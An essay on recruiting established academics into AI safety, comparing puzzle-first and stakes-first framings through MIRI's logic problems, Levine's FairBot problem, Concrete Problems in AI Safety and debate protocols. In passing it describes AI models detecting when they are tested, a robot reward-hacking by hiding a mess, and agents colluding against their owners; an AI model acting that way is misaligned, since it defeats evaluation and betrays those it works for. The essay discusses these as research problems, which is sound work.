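# Recruiting established academics into AI safety: presenting it as an interesting problem or as an important one

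## Why recruit established academics, and what the two framings are

AI safety is research meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including systems more capable than today's. Alignment is the part of AI safety that aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Other parts include testing what a system can do before release, monitoring it afterwards and preparing institutions for failures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes several problems that have become pressing over the past year. Some models can detect when an evaluator is testing them, which makes the results hard to trust. Developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and people may struggle to check the overseers. Many in the field also worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of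 an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Field-building is organised work to increase the number and quality of people working in a research field. In AI safety, field-builders have set up many programmes for students. They have also tried for years to recruit established academics, meaning researchers with a record and a reputation in a field, typically professors or senior scientists. They disagree about whether to approach these academics with a good technical puzzle or with an explanation of what is at stake.

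### What a professor brings

Students give up less than professors by changing topic, so the case for approaching professors has to rest on what students cannot supply, which is partly technical skill. Some alignment problems resemble problems that another discipline has studied for decades. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, funds established researchers through a grant programme called the Alignment Project, and its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes some of their work. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design, the study of how rules and incentives shape behaviour, to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to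 predict which solution they will settle on, so Silverstein and Ganguli want one whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. A newcomer would need years to reach the starting point of either project.

A professor who takes up a safety problem can also bring along doctoral students and postdocs and teach them how to do research. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an online essay addressed to people already in the field, describes the shortage of experienced mentors as possibly the main bottleneck.

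Established academics are also gatekeepers. They referee papers, sit on grant panels and appoint other professors, so their view of what is respectable determines how much working on safety harms a younger colleague's career. That harm was once serious. Seth Baum's *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018) cites the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who described colleagues avoiding work on advanced future AI for fear of losing their respectability. Professors who never work on safety themselves can still reduce the harm by judging safety papers on their merits.

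Governments also turn to professors when they want a reliable account of the science. The nations that attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley mandated the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine nations nominated members of its advisory panel, but the experts, led by the Montréal professor Yoshua Bengio, kept full discretion over the content. Governments would be unlikely to give an advocacy group the same freedom.

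None of this shows that the work itself belongs in universities. Commenters on *The role of academia in AI Safety* objected that companies and independent researchers had done a disproportionate share of the work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's answers from its internal parts. The reply was that academics had produced SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for explaining a model's predictions. The argument needs a distinction that one commenter drew between persuading talented people in academia to work on the problem and moving safety projects into universities.

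### Two letters to one professor

The interesting-problem framing presents AI safety first as a technical or intellectual puzzle, with the stakes second or absent. The important-problem framing presents it first by what is at stake, with the technical content second. Imagine a professor of computational complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are to solve and to check. An interesting-problem letter to her might run:

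> Two powerful provers argue opposite sides of a question before a verifier who can check only a few steps. The dishonest prover may build an argument with a flaw that even the honest prover cannot feasibly find. Is there a protocol that lets the honest prover still win, using reasonable resources? Your work on interactive proofs seems relevant.

An important-problem letter might run:

> Within a few years, AI systems may do work that no human can check, including making later systems safe. If we cannot tell an honest answer from a persuasive false one, we could lose control of these systems for good. Very few people with your training are working on this. Would you consider it?

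Both letters are about the same research question, how a weak judge can supervise a stronger system. Given only one letter, the professor could work on the puzzle for a year without learning why anyone outside complexity theory cares, or agree with every word of the warning and have no idea what to try.

In practice, recruiters mix the two framings. On the front page of the Alignment Project, UK AISI calls alignment a "critical generational challenge" and prints endorsements from professors, including the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. In the programme's research agenda, UK AISI sets out "discipline-specific questions" and advises readers to skip to their own area. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Geoffrey Irving (2025) led with fit rather than importance or interest. Fit means how closely a proposed safety problem matches the skills, methods and current projects of the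 person it is meant for. Irving was writing to users of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and he told them their skills would help with hardening the software on which safety depends and with formalising mathematical safety results.

### Interest, importance and tractability

A problem is interesting if it holds a particular researcher's curiosity, important if solving it would have large consequences, and tractable if someone can make progress on it. Arguments about recruitment tend to conflate these three properties, as did one talk that field-builders like to quote.

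In *You and Your Research*, the mathematician Richard Hamming (1986) recalled asking the chemists at his lunch table at Bell Laboratories what the important problems of their field were, and later why they were not working on them. He soon had to find somewhere else to eat. Hamming considered a problem important only if someone had a way to attack it. "It's not the consequence that makes a problem important," he told his audience. Nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, and Hamming denied that these were important problems because nobody had a way to attack them, even though success at any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize.

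By that standard, the warning letter does not yet describe an important problem, since it offers no way to attack it. Recruiters usually call a problem important because of its stakes alone, and the important-problem framing uses the word in this looser sense. Hamming's rule is also stricter than the practice he admired. He thought great scientists keep ten to twenty important problems in mind while they look for an attack, and drop everything else when they find one. A professor could keep alignment on such a list for years before working on it.

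In *Criteria for scientific choice*, first published in 1963, the physicist Alvin Weinberg (1964) asked how a government should choose among fields of science when it cannot pay for them all. He separated criteria internal to a field from external ones. The internal criteria concern how well the field does its science, including whether it is ripe for progress and whether its researchers are good. The external criteria concern why anyone should pursue the field. They are technological merit, social merit and scientific merit, the last being how much the field illuminates neighbouring ones. Weinberg gave the external criteria more weight. In *Two open letters* (Weisskopf and Weinberg, 1964), the particle physicist Victor Weisskopf accepted all three external criteria but disagreed on another point.

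Weinberg thought high-energy physics had plenty of interesting work and excellent people, but essentially no bearing on human welfare or technology. He worried less about the money it took than about the talent, which other fields could have used. A recruiter who writes to a string theorist about AI risk is making much the same complaint about one person's talent. Weinberg thought the behavioural sciences had the opposite problem, because they mattered enormously to human affairs but their researchers mostly did not see how to attack the important problems. Commenters on *The role of academia in AI Safety* said something similar about alignment when they called it pre-paradigmatic, meaning that the field did not yet have agreed problems and methods. That description fits less well now that Casper and Mindermann can fill a long report with concrete research directions.

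Academic careers reward intellectual merit more than benefit to society. Baum gives the example of the US National Science Foundation, which judges proposals on both intellectual merit and broader impacts. Intellectual merit wins grants and places in top journals, and scientists often treat broader impacts as less important. Baum calls the view that AI is worth developing for its own sake "intellectualist" and the view that it should be developed for its effects on society "societalist". He acknowledges that a societalist can do first-rate work by ordinary scientific standards.

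Donald Stokes wrote a book, *Pasteur's Quadrant*, about that kind of overlap. He rejected the picture of a single line from basic to applied research and drew a grid instead, which Washington State Magazine's *Pasteur's Quadrant* describes. The vertical axis is for research that seeks to understand something basic, and the horizontal axis is for research with a practical use in view. Niels Bohr's physics of the atom is high on understanding and low on use, and Thomas Edison's inventions are the reverse. Louis Pasteur's work is high on both, because he learned what microbes do while trying to stop spoilage and disease. *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant* points out that Stokes did not rank Pasteur's quadrant above the others.

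The complexity theorist's two letters describe the same problem along the grid's two axes. Some problems are both interesting and important, so a recruiter doesn't have to choose between the two, only which to mention first and to whom. The grid has no axis for tractability, though, so she might still make no progress on a problem in Pasteur's corner.

### Wanting to, and having reasons to anyway

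Both letters try to make the professor want to do the work, whereas a grant can recruit someone who does not especially want to. Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, calls these approaches intrinsic and extrinsic. Extrinsic measures impose constraints or incentives on AI researchers so that they pursue beneficial AI even if they would rather not. Intrinsic measures encourage them to want to pursue it, through social norms, respected messengers or a more appealing way of framing the message. Curiosity about a proof and fear of a catastrophe both come from within the researcher, so both framings are intrinsic measures.

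Baum argues that the two kinds of measure interact, because researchers react to measures others impose on them, and their reaction can decide whether those measures work. Laws that require dog owners to clean up after their dogs generally succeed with very little enforcement, while some people believe a ban on flag burning would lead to more burnt flags. A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* made a comparable prediction about endowing a university chair in the subject. The commenter expected the university to take the money, spend it on whatever its professors would have done anyway, and use the new label in its press releases. Baum had little earlier research on promoting beneficial AI to draw on, so he borrowed examples from areas such as environmental protection. His distinction is a guide to where to look, and he does not estimate how large any effect is.

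### Five stages of recruitment

A framing has at least five jobs to do, and the complexity theorist could stop after any of them, so which framing works better may depend on the job.

1. Giving a hearing: she reads the letter and agrees to a conversation.
2. Changing a belief: she comes to think that the problem is real, or that serious people can work on it.
3. Stating an intention: she says she would like to try.
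4. Taking an action: she applies for a grant, gives a student a safety topic or moves some of her own time.
5. Producing useful safety work: she or the student gets a result that helps.

Convincing academics that a problem is important is not evidence that they will work on it. Dave McCall, one of the chemists at Hamming's lunch table, told him that autumn that he had thought all summer about the important problems in his field. He had not changed his research, but he found the exercise well worthwhile. McCall would have appeared as a convert in a survey of attitudes but not in a count of new projects. People who talk to academics about AI safety report the same gap between agreeing and acting.

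Some invented figures show how much the comparison can depend on the stage at which results are counted. Suppose that 100 professors receive the puzzle and another 100 receive the warning. The puzzle leads to 40 conversations, and one in twenty of those leads to a project, which makes two projects. The warning leads to only 10 conversations, but three in ten of those lead to a project, which makes three. The puzzle therefore produces four times as many conversations but fewer projects. If both of the puzzle projects then turn out useful and only one of the others does, the puzzle is ahead again. The final yield is the product of the rates at every stage, and a framing can easily raise one rate while lowering another. Hearing the case takes a professor half an hour, but acting on it means changing topic and losing publications, citations, funding and standing. A letter that persuaded her to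 listen may give her no reason to accept those losses.

How far she has to go also depends on why people wanted to recruit her. If they wanted a fair referee, a change in belief is enough, but if they wanted her skill with interactive proofs, she has to do useful work.

Views on recruiting established academics fall roughly into four groups. Advocates of the interesting-problem framing think that established researchers follow their curiosity, and that a well-posed puzzle will reach people who would be put off by talk of catastrophe. Advocates of the important-problem framing respond that only the stakes give researchers a reason to choose this puzzle over others and to keep working on the parts that matter. A third group thinks both sides overrate the recruiting letter, and that fit, career prospects and money decide most cases. A fourth doubts that the recruits will help much, because academic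 incentives pull them towards streetlighting, or working on problems because they are easy to make progress on, whether or not they matter.

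## The case for presenting an interesting problem

The case for presenting AI safety as an interesting problem starts with a guess about why so few of the best researchers work on it. On LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of alignment, *Why are the people who could be doing safety research, but aren't* asked readers to imagine the 50 people who would contribute most to technical alignment research but were working on something else. One contributor first considered that alignment might look like a risky career because it had no settled place in universities. But OpenAI and DeepMind were exciting and fairly safe employers, and the best mathematicians weren't seeking jobs there either. The contributor concluded that such people "primarily pick topics that they find interesting, not important". Convincing them that they should work in a field doesn't necessarily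 make them fascinated by it.

In the same exchange, this advice depended on what alignment needs. Some great physicists worked on the atomic bomb because of the stakes, but by then much of the work was engineering. One comment argued that if alignment instead needs new basic theory, recruiters should stop promoting the open problems as important and try to make them interesting.

The argument has three independent premises: leading researchers choose their topics out of curiosity, curiosity keeps them working on a topic for years, and a well-posed problem can attract someone who has no view, or the wrong view, about the future of AI.

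### Curiosity as a motive

Andrew Critch wrote *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* (2016), a page of problems, for the many mathematicians, logicians and theoretical computer scientists he was meeting who wanted to know what they could contribute. Instead of first justifying the problems' relevance, he told readers to see whether any seemed intrinsically interesting, since he thought that would largely decide whether they worked on them anyway. One problem is how an agent should manage its beliefs and decisions with exactly one gigabyte of memory, a one-gigahertz processor and a terabyte of disk space. Critch explains the connection with safety only after stating the problem. If people can prove things about how such an agent reasons, they depend less on testing a dangerous system to find out what it does.

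Critch was writing from experience, but with people who were already curious enough to talk to him. The other replies on LessWrong offer rival explanations. One was that nearly everyone, including the very able, follows habit and the example of colleagues, and that explicit arguments rarely change anybody's career. Another was that people discount the distant future, and no argument can make them stop. A third was that most of the 50 had never encountered the problem, or had encountered a bad version of it. This third explanation fits well with the curiosity argument, because the 50 could include researchers who would be captivated by the right puzzle. If habit is the explanation, a better puzzle won't help much. Nobody in the exchange had asked any of the 50, so the first premise rests on the impressions of people who know some mathematicians.

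The second premise has a plausible mechanism. A mathematician with a precise problem can find out whether a proof works, and a failed proof usually suggests what to try next. Fear of a catastrophe doesn't give them that kind of week-to-week guidance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation, similarly thought that in research generally, working on a question where you can tell whether your proof is correct was worth more than verbal argument and intuition.

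One contributor to the LessWrong exchange had seen people move into alignment and do a lot of good when they found it both important and interesting and could cope with the social consequences. The contributor considered it a red flag when people found alignment important but lacked curiosity or understanding, because they could use up a lot of resources while making simple mistakes. This account supports choosing curious recruits, but not leaving out the stakes, since the successful recruits also found the work important.

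MIRI set out the third premise when it reorganised itself around mathematics. MIRI (2013) observed that research on the strategic side of AI risk often failed to gain academic traction because it was speculative and depended on several assumptions that other researchers might not share. One was the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. If an argument needs four independent assumptions and a professor gives each a 70 per cent chance of being right, she should give all four together only about a 24 per cent chance (0.7⁴). A mathematics problem doesn't require researchers to accept such assumptions. Anyone with the right background can understand it quickly, and can want to solve it without sharing MIRI's opinion of its importance.

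Within hours of MIRI posting a draft result on its blog, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers and several other professional mathematicians had read it and commented. Gowers would probably not have responded so quickly to a warning about superintelligence from a small non-profit. But a blog comment is only a hearing, the first of the five stages of recruitment, and is not evidence that the reader changed topic.

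The third premise also moves the disagreement about AI to the choice of problem. A mathematician can solve the problem without believing anything about the future, but whoever chose it must have believed a good deal about the future to prefer it to any other problem in logic. If that person chose badly, a recruit who knows only the problem has no way of noticing.

A year later, MIRI had reason to think that the stakes alone were not enough. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) describes people who agreed that the problem looked important and then asked for the technical research agenda. They wanted to know, "What could my students and I do about it?", as a professor would, and could go no further without a problem to work on. This is good evidence that recruiters need puzzles. It leaves open whether the puzzle should come first, since these people had evidently already heard about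 the importance.

### From AI agents to a problem in logic

The most developed recent attempt to recruit mathematicians is *Math for AI Safety*, a survey by the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026). Levine organized it by mathematical field so that readers can turn straight to their own. Each section explains what is at stake, works through at least one theorem and ends with at least one open problem that a working mathematician could attempt with no experience of AI safety. The problems come from MAIS, a public collection that Levine started. The section on logic and game theory starts with a worry about AI and turns it into an exact question in steps, each more precise and further from the original worry than the last.

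The worry is that AI agents will increasingly deal with one another on people's behalf, and that the outcome may be bad for everyone. Levine models this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two sensible players end up with 1 point each when they could have had 2.

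"Bad for everyone" now has a definite meaning, and a mathematician can ask when the players avoid it. But real dealings between agents may involve many parties and rounds, and the payoffs don't include the effects on the people the agents work for. Proving that agents can cooperate therefore doesn't necessarily make AI safer, because two AI systems that cooperate might be colluding against their owners, a hazard Levine himself raises.

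In the next step, the players become programs that can read each other's source code before they choose. A program called CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots cooperate with each other, and no opponent can exploit either of them. However, a CliqueBot will defect against a program that behaves the same way but has an extra space in its code.

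Giving the players each other's code makes it possible to prove what they will do, but it assumes that they can work out an agent's behaviour from its code, which people cannot yet do with today's AI. A neural network's behaviour depends on the enormous number of values it acquired in training, and Levine points out that even the engineers who design such systems often can't understand how they reach an answer.

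A better program would respond to what the opponent does, regardless of how its code is written. FairBot cooperates if it can prove in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, that the opponent cooperates with it. When two FairBots meet, each seems to need a proof about the other before it can cooperate, so it is far from obvious that either will find one. Barász, Christiano and their co-authors proved that both find a proof and therefore cooperate.

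The proof needs two pieces of notation. "PA ⊢ φ" means that a proof of the sentence φ exists in PA. Since every proof can be coded as a number, and PA is about numbers, there is also a sentence inside PA which states that some number codes a proof of φ. Logicians write this sentence as □φ. Löb's theorem connects the two:

If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove "if φ is provable, then φ", then PA can already prove φ. So PA cannot prove this implication for any sentence φ that it cannot prove. This is odd, because it might seem that PA should be able to prove the implication for every sentence.

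Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate", and suppose PA contains a proof of φ. That proof also establishes, for each FairBot, that its opponent cooperates. Each FairBot searches through all possible proofs, so each will eventually find the one it needs and cooperate, which makes φ true. This argument is simple enough to carry out inside PA, so PA ⊢ (□φ → φ). Löb's theorem then gives PA ⊢ φ. Since the proof exists, both FairBots find it and cooperate.

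Nobody can exploit FairBot either. It cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and the opponent then does cooperate, as long as PA proves nothing false about what programs do.

For a logician this is a lovely result, and Levine calls it deeply surprising. But it has also taken her far from AI agents, which don't negotiate by working through every proof in arithmetic. Levine mentions alternatives that stay closer to real agents. An agent could simulate its opponent, but occasionally act without doing so, to keep the two from simulating each other forever. Or it could have degrees of confidence about what the opponent will do before any proof is available.

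FairBot's search has no limit, so Critch devised a version, FairBotₖ, that considers only proofs up to length k. Two copies cooperate once k is large enough. This version is more realistic, since any actual computer has limits, and it raises the question of how large k must be.

Levine poses that question as open problem MAIS-01. Suppose that a formal system has a proof of □P → P that is k symbols long. By Löb's theorem it also has a proof of P. How many symbols might the shortest proof of P require, in terms of k and the length of P? Levine writes that a polynomial bound with explicit constants would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". He also suggests starting smaller, by programming a bounded proof search in a weak formal system, giving it two particular agents, and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate. A doctoral student could start on that without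 waiting for the theory.

A solution to MAIS-01 would be a theorem about the lengths of proofs. It would matter to safety if future agents come to trust one another through something like bounded proof search, but otherwise might matter very little. A proof theorist can judge whether the problem is good mathematics, but her training does not help her judge how likely agents are to establish trust this way.

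Levine appeals to importance as well as curiosity. His abstract opens with the threat that AI will outpace human understanding and control, and his introduction describes how people might gradually lose power as companies, governments and armies come to consist mostly of AI agents. He distinguishes three attitudes among mathematicians. The artisanal mathematician values a theorem for its beauty and the understanding it brings, the industrial mathematician uses AI to produce more mathematics, and the civic mathematician looks for the problems whose solution would most benefit people outside mathematics. Levine invites readers to try the third, and says he chose the word "civic" to suggest a duty to the community. The same person can hold all three attitudes, so a reader may still solve MAIS-01 for its beauty. But because the paper mixes the two framings, if it recruits people, the paper alone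 won't show which framing persuaded them.

Earlier recruiters did not have to worry that an AI model might solve the problem before a recruit could. In the 2026 LessWrong thread *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a mathematician described colleagues' alarm at daily news of amateurs who ask an AI model to prove a major theorem and find that it works. These models do best on precisely stated problems. Levine wrote his survey with AI collaborators, and he reported in the thread that Claude and GPT had generated more than 100 pages of open problems while he was writing it. A professor might reasonably wonder whether MAIS-01 will still be open by the time she is free to work on it. The human contribution may shift towards deciding which questions are worth stating, and to do that she would need to understand the stakes.

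### MIRI and the mathematicians

MIRI had tried something similar more than a decade before. Under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute, it sought out young mathematicians and computer scientists rather than professors. *Reaching young math/compsci talent* explains that the institute wanted young people because they were more open to radical ideas, had not yet settled into careers and status games, and were supposedly better at inventing new mathematics. One of its best tools was Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which turned out to have many readers in university mathematics departments.

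In 2013 the institute changed its name, cut back its public outreach and made mathematics its priority. Its aim was "Friendly AI", an AI that could keep improving itself while retaining humane values. MIRI divided the open questions into mathematics problems and philosophy problems, which nobody yet knew how to state clearly. It hoped to state the philosophy problems precisely enough to turn them into mathematics, as Claude Shannon had done when he gave information an exact definition. It had already begun to hold small workshops. The first, in November 2012, had four participants and produced a new probabilistic logic that found a way round a famous limit on how far a formal language can define its own truth. The second had twelve participants. MIRI expected later workshops to cost only about $5,000 each, so it could afford to try different formats and people.

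*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013), which came out of these workshops and was written for readers with a strong background in mathematics, shows the kind of problem MIRI was offering. It concerns an AI that will replace itself with a new version only if it can prove that the new version will act safely. The new version will also act on what it proves, so the old one must establish that those proofs can be trusted. If both use the same formal system, the old version must prove □φ → φ for every sentence φ that might come up. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved all of those would prove every sentence, including false ones. The theorem that lets two FairBots cooperate therefore stops an AI from approving a successor whose formal system is as strong as its own, at least by this simple route. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around part of the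 obstacle and left open the harder case of agents that reason with probabilities.

They admitted that this was very far from how a realistic AI would work, and defended it by analogy with chess. A description of how to play perfect chess with infinite computing power is a long way from a working chess computer. But someone who can't give even that description is confused about chess, and won't build a good chess computer either.

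A critic in the discussion objected that there might be ten billion equally plausible ways to model a self-improving AI, in which case work on any one of them would almost certainly prove irrelevant. The critic asked why researchers shouldn't model it on the Chinese economy, which also improves itself. Yudkowsky answered that research has to start somewhere, and that a crude formal model at least lets people state exactly what it lacks. That seems right as a defence of exploratory research, but it is weaker as a defence of recruiting with the results, because a recruit who came for the puzzle may be happy to stay with the crude model, which is how streetlighting begins. MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* notes a related danger, that people seem much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out" than at turning mathematics into engineering.

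By MIRI's own account, the new strategy increased its output. Its *2013 in Review* counts about as much public-facing research on Friendly AI in that year as in all previous years combined. The supply of puzzles was still a constraint, though. According to Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky told the foundation that October that his next task was to describe a batch of open problems as quickly as possible, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook. The increase in papers suggests that the workshops were productive, but it doesn't show how many established academics took up the work, or whether any who did would have ignored a plain account of the risk.

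### Problems for people who train models

MIRI's puzzles suited logicians, but most machine learning researchers run experiments. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues published a list of five research problems for them, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and illustrated each with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter (avoiding side effects), or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees any dirt (avoiding reward hacking, which is scoring well without doing the task). It might need more human feedback than anyone has time to give (scalable oversight), push a wet mop into an electrical socket while experimenting (safe exploration), or carry habits it learned in one building into another where they are dangerous (coping with changed conditions).

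Amodei and his colleagues acknowledged the public discussion of superintelligent agents, but thought people could usefully discuss accidents without such extreme scenarios. A researcher could therefore work on any of the five problems while thinking that talk of extinction was nonsense. Compared with MAIS-01, the problems are less exact and much closer to systems that people build. Their stakes are still visible, though as small as a broken vase.

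Other researchers have since cited the paper thousands of times, so it reached them and gave the field a shared vocabulary. But citations are a poor measure of recruitment, because someone who already worked on exploration or robustness could cite the paper without changing their research. Machine learning was also growing so fast in those years that almost any successful paper gathered readers.

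### Did the puzzles recruit anyone?

In 2026 a contributor to *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* asked whether turning open alignment problems into neat mathematics problems had accomplished anything. The contributor remembered this as a strategy to "nerd-snipe" people, slang for catching technical people with a puzzle they can't put down. The contributor had two kinds of success in mind. A puzzle might have drawn in someone who would have dismissed the general arguments about AI risk, and who later came to understand them. Or the puzzle might have produced useful work.

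Nobody who replied in the thread named such a person, which is discouraging because the question was simple and went to the community that had tried the strategy. It is still only weak evidence of failure, since people who could have answered may not have seen the thread. Levine announced his new collection of problems there, which is evidence that a mathematician still believes in the approach, but not that it has worked before.

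Some of the replies suggest why there might be few. One commenter thought many of the problems were either ill-defined or too hard, and a working mathematician agreed. General questions about what programs can prove tend to be intractable because programs are so varied, and mathematicians make progress only where they find extra structure. Other problems are not yet mathematics. For example, an agent may need to consider what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true in order to reason properly about its choices. Nothing in mathematics corresponds to that, so someone has to do the philosophy first. Another commenter doubted that anyone could point newcomers to the parts of alignment that matter. If these commenters are right, the third premise is true of well-posed problems, but few well-posed problems bear on safety. Levine's habit of ending with a small case that somebody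 could compute looks like a sensible response because it makes the problems easier to start, but it doesn't make them more relevant.

A postdoc in mathematical physics who was leaving academia for AI safety reported that Resolution, a research organisation in the field, had closed its learning theory team to new applications because it had too many to handle. The team was not short of interested people at the time, though this is only one team and the applicants may not have been professors.

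### The physicists who read Schrödinger

Erwin Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* is a famous example of a puzzle drawing scientists into a new field. The book, published in 1944, was based on public lectures the physicist had given in Dublin the year before. He asked how physics and chemistry could account for what happens inside a living thing, and found a paradox in heredity. Physical laws are usually reliable because they average over huge numbers of atoms. A gene contains relatively few atoms, yet a family can pass on the same distinctive lip for centuries. Schrödinger proposed that the hereditary material was an "aperiodic crystal", a stable molecule whose irregular pattern carried a code, and suggested that studying life might reveal new laws of physics. Francis Crick, James Watson and Maurice Wilkins, who shared a Nobel Prize for their work on the structure of DNA, all said the book had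 influenced them.

The precedent is encouraging, but most of these scientists were not established academics. Watson was a zoology student when he read Schrödinger's book, Crick had not finished his doctorate, and Wilkins was a physicist early in his career. Max Delbrück, whose model of the gene Schrödinger borrowed, had moved from physics to biology in the 1930s after hearing a lecture by Niels Bohr. He too was responding to an intellectual puzzle, but he was also young, and the book played no part in his move.

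Other factors besides the puzzle helped bring physicists into biology. In *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), the historian Lily Kay described how the Rockefeller Foundation had been paying to bring the methods of the physical sciences into biology since before the war. Wilkins said in his Nobel lecture that he had worked on the atomic bomb, had lost some of his interest in physics partly because of it, and was already looking for a new field when he read Schrödinger. The testimony also comes from people whose move went very well, and nobody counted the physicists who enjoyed the book but went back to physics.

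How Schrödinger wrote may have mattered as much as the puzzle. Leah Ceccarelli, a scholar of rhetoric, argued in *Shaping Science with Rhetoric* (2001) that his remarks about new laws let physicists and biologists each find what they hoped for. The molecular biologist Max Perutz concluded in 1987 that the true parts of the book were not original, and that most of the original parts were known to be false when Schrödinger wrote them. If so, the book is the best support for MIRI's view that a crude problem can be a useful beginning. Its readers joined laboratories that were taking X-ray pictures of large molecules, where experiments could correct them, instead of spending their careers looking for new laws of physics. A recruit to MAIS-01 has no close equivalent to move on to.

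Some mathematicians are now restless, as Wilkins was. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes explaining the dangers of AI to mathematician colleagues, who used to respond only with incredulous stares. In 2026 they also asked what they should do next, mostly because they feared for their own jobs. A mathematician who already expects to change topic gives up less by trying an alignment problem than one whose research is going well, so the same puzzle might attract her more today than it attracted her colleagues in 2013.

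## The case for presenting an important problem

If the complexity theorist takes up the puzzle in the first letter, she still has to choose a version of the problem, judge whether it deserves more of her time than her old research, and recognise when the work has stopped being useful. Advocates of the important-problem framing think she will make these judgements better if she understands what the work is for, and that she is entitled to know.

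### Choosing the version that matters

The most elegant version of a research problem may not be the most useful. Both letters to the theorist were about debate between two AI systems, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). They showed that a judge with limited time could in principle use two perfect debaters to settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though it may take an astronomical amount of time. A judge who hears from only one debater can settle far fewer questions, essentially those whose right answers have short proofs.

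This is an attractive theorem, but the honest debater may need exponentially many steps, more than any real machine could carry out. A dishonest system could then win because defending the truth would take too many steps. Five years later, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who can take exponentially many. Someone who only wanted a good theorem could have gone on to ask what even more powerful debaters can prove, but the question about limited debaters is more pressing for anyone who expects to rely on the answer.

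A recruiter can also include the resource limit in the problem statement, as the first letter did. The theorist can then work on the right version without having a view about catastrophe. Knowing the stakes helps most when the recruit has to make a vague problem precise herself, and least when the problem is already as exact as MAIS-01.

### Paying to move

Professors have usually spent decades finding the problems they like best. If interest is all that matters to a professor, she will move only if a new problem interests her more than her present work by enough to outweigh what she would lose by changing topic. If she also cares about the stakes, a less interesting problem can be enough. For example, using invented values on a single scale, suppose her interest in her present work is 8 and her loss from changing topic is 3. A new problem would have to score more than 11 on interest alone,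 but one that scores 7 is enough if the stakes are worth more than 4 to her.

Recruiters who present AI safety as an important problem assume that the stakes will add to an academic's interest in it. A letter about catastrophe could instead put her off before she reads about the problem itself. Still, some academics who moved into the field, including Yoshua Bengio and the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, gave the stakes as a reason.

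The stakes can also matter to people who doubt the danger. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains why he joined the scientific advisory panel of Tsimerman's new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. He was not an expert and had always worried more about climate change, but he didn't know how worried he ought to be about AI, and with so much at stake he wanted as many people as possible to think about it seriously. He argues that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million (0.001 × 8.2 billion people). If that took 1,000 mathematicians, each would account for about 8,000 of those lives, which would outweigh a few unwritten papers.

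The weak point of the argument is the 0.1 per cent, which is a supposition. Almost any small fraction of eight billion people is an impressive number, and the calculation doesn't show whether a particular professor's project would contribute anything. The argument may not even favour research. Gowers reports that Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more for safety than better theory, especially in the short term. A professor who accepts the argument could reasonably decide to campaign for a treaty instead of using her skill with interactive proofs, which is what the recruiter wanted.

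Gowers responded to MIRI's puzzle with a blog comment in 2013. Thirteen years later, he joined an institute's advisory panel because of the stakes. But AI had changed enormously in the meantime, and advising an institute requires much less of a mathematician than changing research topic.

### Candour

Suppose a recruiter chooses a logic problem out of fear that AI could cause human extinction, but presents it to a professor as an interesting question without mentioning that fear. The professor may put her reputation behind the work and assign a doctoral student to it for four years. If she later learned why the recruiter chose the problem, she could fairly feel misled.

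Mathematicians do sometimes care what their theorems are for, which counts against the reply that funders of pure mathematics rarely explain why they fund it and nobody complains. The US National Security Agency has long paid for research in number theory. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of its surveillance in 2013, Alexander Beilinson of the University of Chicago urged the American Mathematical Society to cut its ties with the agency.

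To be candid, a recruiter must mention the stakes, but does not have to mention them first. A letter that opens with the puzzle and explains its purpose in the second paragraph is honest. The objection therefore applies only to versions of the interesting-problem framing that leave the stakes out.

### Stakes first, mathematics second

Levine discusses the risks only briefly in his survey and refers readers who want them explained to *Existential Risk from AI* (2026), an exposition for mathematicians by the combinatorialist Xiaoyu He. The exposition argues that AI poses a substantial risk to humanity's existence, partly because it may give people dangerous new technologies even before it becomes superintelligent. Xiaoyu He then wrote a follow-up for mathematicians who accept this argument and want to know what it has to do with them.

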